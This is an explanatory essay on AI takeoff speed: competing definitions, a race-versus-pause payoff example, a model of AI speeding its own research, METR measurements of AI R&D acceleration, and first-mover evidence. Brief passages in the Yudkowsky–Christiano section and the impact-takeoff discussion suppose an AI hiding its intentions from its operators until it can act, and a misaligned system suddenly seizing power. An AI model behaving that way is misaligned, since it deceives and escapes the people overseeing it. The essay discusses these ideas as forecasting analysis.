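# How takeoff speed changes the case for racing, pausing or sharing safety research at AI labs

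## What is takeoff speed, and what choices does a lab face?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts at AI research to far exceeding them. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, and progress might speed up a great deal if it did nearly all of it. Some people expect takeoff to last months, others expect years, and many sceptics expect no real takeoff at all. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, have to plan without knowing who is right. A lab that expects a takeoff of three months has different reasons to hurry or stop than a lab that expects one of ten years.

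People mean different things by "slow" and "fast" takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen definitions, because Barnett repeatedly found that people arguing for one or the other meant something unexpected when pressed. Four of these definitions matter for a lab's decisions.

### Four meanings of "fast takeoff"

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by his definition, though most people today would call it fast. Katja Grace, in her reading guide to that chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, explains that speed matters because it determines which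 responses are feasible. Governments can pass laws during a takeoff that lasts decades, but in one that lasts hours, people can only use what they prepared beforehand.

A second meaning is a discontinuity, a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. Grace measures these jumps in years. If one new system delivers the progress that the old trend would have taken ten years to deliver, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Barnett points out that the result depends heavily on which trend is chosen. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have missed the industrial revolution. Labs act on their views about discontinuities. OpenAI stopped expecting a single breakthrough moment and came to see progress as continuous, and The Decoder reported that the company also changed its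 approach to safety.

A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. In an example from a commenter on the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, AI improves only because labs train it with more computation. The first AI that can transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about 3.3 times as many. If labs enlarge their biggest training runs by that factor every year, the takeoff lasts one year and progress stays on trend throughout. The post itself criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may even be quicker in calendar time, since AI starts helping with AI research earlier.

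The third meaning is economic. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval has to finish before the one-year interval starts because, in a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is itself part of a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles.

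Christiano's "slow" is not slow in any everyday sense. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% recently. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a long attempt to model the transition, restates the test as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and finds that every doubling since 1913 had a ratio below 2. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* goes back further and turns up only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, on sparser records, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. There is also a third possibility, which Barnett calls "no takeoff": output never doubles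 in a year at all. (Output may also lag well behind what AI can do, a problem for any economic measure.)

The fourth meaning concerns whether one project gets far ahead of the others. In a long debate about AI, the economist Robin Hanson argued that growth would not be very uneven between projects, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single system to outstrip everyone's ability to control it. Yet Hanson also thought an economy run on machine intelligence might double in a matter of months. So two people can agree that takeoff will be quick and still disagree about whether anyone will gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other power large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

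### Where takeoff starts and ends

"Human-level" and "superintelligent" are vague terms, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers two more precise markers. Takeoff starts with the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

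Coding is only part of AI research. A lab also needs what the AI Futures Project calls "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore includes further milestones after the automated coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" makes all human AI researchers obsolete. A "superintelligent AI researcher" outperforms the lab's best human researcher by twice as much as that person outperforms the lab's median researcher.

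Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how soon takeoff begins. In 2026, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030. That timeline leaves open whether the rest of takeoff lasts three months or fifteen years. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that much of today's disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of takeoff speed. Many people who are relaxed about the risk expect human-level AI quite soon but don't expect it to change the physical world very fast afterwards.

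Timelines and takeoff speed interact. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set them out as a two-by-two grid, and many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. This was partly because starting early leaves less of an overhang of unused chips that could feed a sudden jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends this view but concedes that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, if anyone could arrange it. It claims only that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely.

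Davidson also distinguishes capability takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effect on the economy and the world. The main capability measure in Davidson's report is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. One impact measure is the time it takes annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%. Either takeoff could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety worries might keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, making impact takeoff slow even if capability takeoff is fast. Impact takeoff could be the faster one if rules kept AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, suddenly took power.

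All of these speeds depend partly on what labs decide. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. In its scenario *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes, and in 2040 if the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. So a forecast of a one-year takeoff describes what would happen if nobody slowed development.

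### The choices open to a lab

A lab can race, which means pushing capabilities as fast as it can to be first. Greed is one motive, but there is also a safety argument. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) argues that in the competition between the United States and China, every month of lead matters for safety, and the greatest danger comes from a tight race. The idea is that a leader who is far enough ahead can use some of that lead to be cautious.

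A lab can also pause alone, stopping its capability work while its rivals are free to continue. It can share safety research, giving competitors its tests, training methods and ways of monitoring AI. Sharing should make a rival's AI less dangerous, though it may also help the rival move faster. Labs can also pace together, slowing capability progress by agreement or under government rules so that safety work keeps up. A lab can combine some of these choices, for example by publishing its safety methods while racing as hard as it can on everything else.

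The rational choice depends on the lab's aim. A lab might want to maximise its profit, or the chance of what it considers a good outcome, which usually includes its own AI, with its own values, coming first. Or it might want what is best for everyone, whoever wins.

These aims can conflict. In a hypothetical race, a lab has a 60% chance of beating its one rival, and whichever AI comes first carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the lab alone spends three more months on safety, the risk from its own AI falls to 6%, but its chance of being first falls to 40%. If both labs take the three months, both AIs carry a 6% risk and the lab's chance of being first stays at 60%.

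| | Lab first, no catastrophe | Rival first, no catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab races | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Lab alone delays | 37.6% | 54% | 8.4% |
| Both delay | 56.4% | 37.6% | 6% |

If the winner takes all the profit, a lab that cares about money prefers racing to delaying alone, 54% against 37.6%. Delaying alone is better for everyone else, who mainly want to avoid the catastrophe. For a lab that wants a good outcome as it sees it, the choice depends on how much it values a safe win by its rival. If it values that half as much as its own, racing scores 0.72 and delaying alone about 0.65, so it races. It should race unless it values the rival's safe win at more than about 91% of its own, and a lab can sincerely want the world to go well and still value it less than that. The joint delay beats racing for all three aims, ignoring three months of lost revenue, but no lab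 can choose it alone.

A lab's public statements are weak evidence of which aim it pursues. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's 2023 statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

### How speed bears on the choice

Takeoff speed determines the numbers in a table like the one above by affecting four quantities, whose effects don't all go in the same direction.

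Most obviously, takeoff speed affects how much a lab gains by being first. Cotra describes a view in which AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, then produces centuries' worth of physical technology in months, weeks or even days. If that is right, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. On the slower view, AI must also automate factories and chip production before the feedback begins, so the change takes years. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a project whose abilities grew quickly enough could come to dominate everyone else, especially if few people saw it coming. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

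Takeoff speed also affects how much time is available for safety work. Davidson argues that the most useful work will probably be on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A faster takeoff leaves less time with those systems, and less time for warning shots, the early accidents that might persuade people the risk is real. This favours slowing down, even though the bigger prize favours speeding up. Calendar time may overstate the loss, however, because if AI does much of the safety research too, a month in the middle of a fast takeoff could include far more of it than a month today. Barnett notes that some people would rather measure takeoff by the work needed to make AI safe than by calendar time, although that is harder to measure.

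The same lead also matters more in a faster takeoff. A lab three months ahead at the start of a six-month takeoff is halfway through before its rival begins. In a five-year takeoff, three months is a twentieth of the total, and the rival has years to copy, hire and catch up. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave fewer serious competitors because progress has less time to spread. But Grace argues that, as long as most of the leading project's improvement comes from the outside world, the outside world is probably improving about as fast.

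The last factor is whether rivals can see a move and respond to it. A pause that competitors cannot observe gives them no reason to pause in return. In the fast scenario that Cotra describes, physical technology hardly changes while software advances rapidly, so outsiders would have little evidence of what was happening. Visibility can also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China and that both sides know it. China then considers whether to accept defeat or do something drastic, such as striking American data centres. It is hard to say how much time there would be for a calmer response. One commenter in the argument over the word "slow" suggests measuring that time directly, from when senior officials realise what is coming to when the first AI systems exist that could take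 over the world if they wanted to.

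## How fast and how abrupt is takeoff likely to be?

Forecasters of AI takeoff disagree mainly about whether AI will get much better in one sudden jump or in small steps that several companies take at about the same time, and about whether AI research will keep speeding up once AI does most of it. The argument about jumps is older, and it matters to labs because a company that makes a big enough jump could leave all its rivals behind at once.

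### Jumps or small steps?

Christiano argued that AI would improve in small steps in the 2018 essay that proposed the doubling test. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, he reasoned, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and bring almost as much economic growth and military power. On this view, annual economic growth would pass 30% on its way from 3% to 3,000%, and by the time the most powerful system arrived, its owner's rivals would have something nearly as good.

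Hanson came to a similar view from the history of innovation. He argues that most progress comes from many small improvements scattered across many firms, which copy and buy from one another, and that a single insight rarely puts one team ahead of everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a 2021 written exchange with Christiano. He agreed that a slightly worse system always comes first, but denied that its effects must be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, the uranium pile was almost critical, but nobody could have used it to power anything. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew slightly slower.

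Some thresholds depend on the world around the AI. A system that can hide 95% of its intentions from its operators has reason to behave well until it can hide all of them, and then to act. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because the regulatory and bureaucratic delays remain. Yudkowsky therefore expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. Self-improvement could also cause a jump, for example if a lab used an AI on a dozen minor internal projects, noticed that it was good at building better AI, and gave it ten times the computing power.

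Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble human brains but who have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano attributes this gap to the fact that evolution never selected for usefulness. Engineers do, so the usefulness of AI should rise steadily even if evolution's results did not. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also design nuclear plants. That suggests some small changes in design bring a huge range of abilities all at once, whatever the designer was aiming at.

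Christiano's argument seems strongest for abilities that labs measure and train for. It is less reassuring about abilities that labs don't intend to produce, including some that worry safety researchers most, such as concealment.

Past technologies provide a rough base rate for abrupt progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons did this for explosive power per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it for the time a message took to cross the ocean. Such jumps are uncommon, and probably rarer still in ordinary technologies, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. A jump in one measure may also matter little at first, as with the telegraph cable, which failed within weeks.

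The industry now looks more like Christiano and Hanson's picture, with several companies close together. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts America's raw lead over China at about four to eight months, but says much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. If the Americans halted, China would need about a year to catch up. Rivals stay close partly by copying, and they could do less of it if the leader kept its best systems to itself.

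### How AI research could speed itself up

Takeoff could be fast without a jump if AI speeds up AI research. Labs improve AI by using more chips and better software, which here includes training methods, data, prompting and the tools built around a model. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson guessed that software had produced about half the progress of the previous five years.

Suppose AI takes over all the research at a lab while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But the AI researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

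In Davidson's example, a single AI researcher spends three months writing three papers. Its findings double the efficiency of its software, so the lab can now run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and research is accelerating. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and research is slowing down. The pace stays constant if it takes six papers, twice as many as the first doubling.

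Forecasters summarise this with a number called r: how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research means all the effort that has ever gone into the problem. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time required changes by half that factor:

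time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1−r)/r)

Each doubling is shorter than the last if r is above 1, and longer if r is below 1. In Davidson's examples, r is about 2.4 when progress accelerates and about 0.7 when it slows.

Here is how long five doublings take, in months, if the first takes six:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
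| Second | 8.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 59 | 30 | 20 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. That takes under two years if r is 1.5 and about five years if r is 0.7.

The formula can't hold forever. With r at 1.5, all the doublings after the fifth would take another nine months combined, so efficiency would become infinite after about 29 months. But software efficiency must have some limit, and r should fall as researchers approach it. The formula is only useful for the early part of takeoff, and nobody knows how long that part lasts.

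The starting speed matters as well as r. Davidson cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. If full automation immediately made progress ten times faster, the first doubling would take less than a month. Five doublings would take about three months with r at 1.5 and about nine months with r at 0.7, compared with almost four years at the old pace. So there could be a short burst of extremely fast progress even if returns diminish steeply enough that research slows down throughout.

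Davidson thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible because a lab could run so many AI researchers. In one illustrative calculation, the chips that trained a model could run it 40 million times a second. Even if the AI needed a thousand of those runs to match one second of human thought, the lab would have the equivalent of 40,000 researchers working without a break. When Davidson gave the talk, the leading labs had hundreds of people doing AI research.

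### What is the value of r?

Estimates of r vary with the software. Epoch AI compared the effort behind successive doublings in efficiency on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The second doubling took slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which puts r just above 1. Davidson calls the data very noisy and warns that image recognition may be a poor guide to general AI. Epoch's estimates for other software fall on both sides of 1, with the chess program Stockfish at about 0.8.

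Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, made a broader estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their range for r at the start of the process is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In the example above, where the first doubling takes six months, five doublings would take 14 months if r is 3.6, two years if it is 1.2 and 49 years if it is 0.4. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that the feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

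These estimates lean towards acceleration, but most of the range comes from judgement. The historical data also come from researchers whose supply of chips was growing. No one has yet observed a field in which the number of researchers grew a thousandfold while their equipment stayed the same.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the feedback?

AI research relies on experiments, many of which need large numbers of chips for weeks. Forty thousand extra researchers won't help much if they all have to wait for results. Davidson considers this the best objection to a rapid software takeoff and reports that many economists take it seriously. On an extreme version of the objection, even unlimited researchers would make progress only two or three times faster.

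A small change to the r model shows how much this could matter. The table assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles the research done each month. If scarce chips meant that doubling the workforce raised research by only 41%, with r still at 1.5, successive doublings would get longer instead of shorter, and five of them would take 38 months instead of 20. Research would then accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

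In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the simpler version, labs could replace chips with researchers fairly easily. In the other, which accounted for experiments near the frontier getting bigger as the models do, they could barely do so at all. With only four companies in the data, it is hard to say which version is right.

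Davidson suggests several ways around the shortage. Plentiful AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop each run once the answer is clear, and analyse the results more carefully. They could also work on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompting, extra training on a narrow task and better tools. These can sometimes improve performance in one area as much as a fivefold, and occasionally a twentyfold, increase in training computation would.

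A related objection is that labs must retrain their models from scratch to use new ideas, which takes months. Davidson replies that a lab making rapid progress could accept a shorter training run. If better software has made training 10,000 times as efficient, the lab might give up two-thirds of that gain to finish in one month instead of three.

Many improvements don't require retraining a model from scratch. Extra training for a particular purpose often takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, and better prompts or tools often need no retraining at all. Davidson still expects the need for large experiments to slow progress somewhat, but doesn't think it rules out a tenfold speed-up.

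### Is AI research already accelerating?

The most widely used measure of AI progress on research-related tasks is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

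This is considerably faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the doubling time was about seven months (METR, 2026). If the new trend continued, AI would handle tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028. At the older rate, that would happen in mid-2030.

The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. When METR revised its test in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this kind of uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

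It is less clear how much these tasks resemble research. Labs can train AI heavily on problems that a computer can mark, like coding and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

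Anthropic has more encouraging results. The think tank IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days they achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the models had a score to try to raise, and researchers have no such score when they must decide which problem is worth a year of work.

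*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam used models' benchmark scores to calculate the time horizons that METR's chart would imply, this time requiring 80% success. Those horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Some of the gap may come from impossible internal tasks, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that the 27-hour horizon applies to everyday work at a lab.

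The best test of the feedback loop is whether labs are now improving their models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that judgement very uncertain.

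According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor fell to 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

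Anthropic's own account was similar, but more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. Its private report had a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this speed-up as the first reason for the industry to slow down.

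IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own testing placed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. The two findings may be compatible, because Epoch tracks the whole industry and a speed-up within one company over a few months would be hard to see in its data. For now, there is decent evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading lab, but the evidence about what happens when AI does all the research is weak.

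### How long do forecasters expect takeoff to last?

The AI Futures Project has used a planning example in which 1.5 years separate the automated coder from top-expert-dominating AI if development runs at full speed, though the group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a similar figure, based on checking the group's earlier scenario against events. In that scenario, takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills the year 2027. Real progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would make takeoff last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in chips and staff to lengthen it further, before counting any help from AI.

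METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. On that forecast, a large part of takeoff could happen within a year. The remaining 35–65% covers all later outcomes, including a takeoff that lasts decades.

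They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the speed-up that lab employees report in their own work gives mid-2028. Running the AI Futures Model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the METR report influenced the group more than any other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

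The model had also failed an important test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. If the model was badly wrong about the past three months, its forecast for the next twelve should have wide error bars in both directions.

The group has also had trouble with its older method, which forecast the automated coder from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one after a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A judgement like that can move a forecast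 by many months.

Others who follow the evidence closely are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the default. He also points out that when growth feeds on itself, small differences in how fast it accelerates can greatly change the outcome.

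Despite the 2018 argument, Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that happened and world output then doubled within a year or so, a four-year doubling would not have time to finish first. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's economic test, even if AI's abilities had grown smoothly and several labs had stayed close together.

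In a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is when Erdil expects the process to finish, so it doesn't settle how long takeoff itself will last. Still, full automation in 2040 would leave far more time for bottlenecks to slow progress and for rivals to catch up than the AI Futures Project's central forecast does.

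Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think their probabilities were hugely different. A lab that accepted Erdil's 20% would still have to prepare for a very fast takeoff within about two years. It would also have to avoid any plan that fails if the fast takeoff never comes, which is the more likely outcome on Erdil's numbers.

### What would show who is right?

Growth in world output won't show in time how abrupt takeoff will be. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the very end, so slow growth is no evidence against his view. Slow growth is also what we should expect if the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are right to think that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. Better evidence has to come from research itself.

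The dispute over chips is about what happens when a lab's AI workforce grows much faster than its supply of chips. If software progress keeps accelerating, researchers can evidently substitute for experiments, and r is high enough to sustain the feedback. If progress jumps once and then settles at two or three times the old rate, the economists Davidson describes were about right. Labs could already measure this by recording the research effort and chips that each efficiency gain takes. In 2023, Davidson urged them to track the pace of software progress and run controlled trials of how much AI helps their staff.

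AI performance on tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations, would help show whether Erdil's or Kokotajlo's forecast is more accurate. METR's staff currently find AI-designed evaluations useless. If they began to adopt them, it would be hard to argue that AI is improving only at problems with checkable answers. If time horizons kept doubling every few months while the evaluations stayed useless, the horizons would be weak evidence of when AI can run a research programme.

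The gap between AI companies is the main indicator of whether progress will come in jumps. Christiano and Hanson would expect other labs to match Anthropic's acceleration within months, as staff, ideas and model outputs spread. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one lab pulled far ahead and its rivals couldn't work out how.

Some of the forecasts can also be tested soon. The AI Futures Project's methods give arrival dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both tasks would fit either side's forecast, so the research measures will be more informative.

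Most of those measures are internal to the labs. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A lab may therefore learn that takeoff has begun, and roughly how fast it is going, months before its rivals or any government does.

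## How much does a lab gain by being first?

Over decades of research, mostly on ordinary products like cameras, nappies and photocopiers, business researchers have found that the first companies in a market often lose their lead, especially when technology changes quickly. The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic has followed the same pattern so far. But a lab that came through takeoff first might gain much more than these companies normally do, because it could end up with power over its rivals as well as more customers.

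### Pioneers in ordinary markets

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a firm gets from being first, apart from any gain from being good. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the early research and found three main sources. A pioneer can keep a technological lead by learning from experience or winning patents, buy up scarce inputs before anyone else wants them, and sign up customers who would later find it hard to switch. *First Mover Advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), an encyclopedia entry, adds network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

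Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's research cheaply and sell to customers who already understand the product. They can wait to see which designs work and what people will pay for. Sometimes a new technology lets them enter the market, and the pioneer responds slowly because it has invested heavily in the old one.

In the 1980s, the evidence seemed to favour pioneers, whose market share averaged about 30% in the standard business databases. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected that survivor bias affected these figures, because the databases covered only firms that still existed and so left out pioneers that had failed. The databases also relied on one person at each firm to report whether it had been a pioneer, and in one database 52% of firms said they had been.

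Golder and Tellis instead looked for books and articles written when each market was new. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the great success story among restaurant chains, though people today might guess McDonald's. About 30 manufacturers were already in the office copier business when Xerox, which many people think invented that market, launched its copier in 1959.

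The study covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, 36 of which had good enough records to measure how the pioneers had done. Golder and Tellis compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

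The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. They did better partly because Golder and Tellis counted a firm as an early leader only if it had succeeded. The figures for pioneers are more informative. Seventeen of the 36 had failed and had no market share, and the other 19 averaged 19%, so the average for the whole group was 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute about half of the gap between their figure and the older 30% to these failures, and most of the rest to firms that had been wrongly counted as pioneers.

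If anything, the sample favoured pioneers, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included categories with famous ones. The study's main limitation is that it measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer might have made good money for ten years before it closed. But UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that being first lowered profits in the long run.

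Pioneers do worst where technology changes fast. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of the pioneers in their sample failed in durable goods, such as video recorders, compared with 28% in consumables, such as soft drinks. They think faster technological change explains the difference. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants could use better technology. In a more recent example, the European companies that pioneered 2G mobile phone networks had higher profits and market shares than their rivals but lost both advantages when 3G arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

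Rapid technological change may hurt the leading AI lab less than it hurts pioneers in other industries, even though few technologies have ever changed faster than AI. If AI does most of the research behind the next AI, the leading lab may also be the first to get the better technology. Mobile network pioneers had no such advantage, because 2G networks didn't help anyone invent 3G.

### Has being first helped AI labs so far?

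OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and then led the industry in revenue for about three and a half years. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Part of that gap comes from differences in how the two companies count cloud sales, as the Chinese finance site CFi.CN notes in *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026).

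OpenAI's growth then stalled. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. These figures are rough, since a few days earlier *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion.

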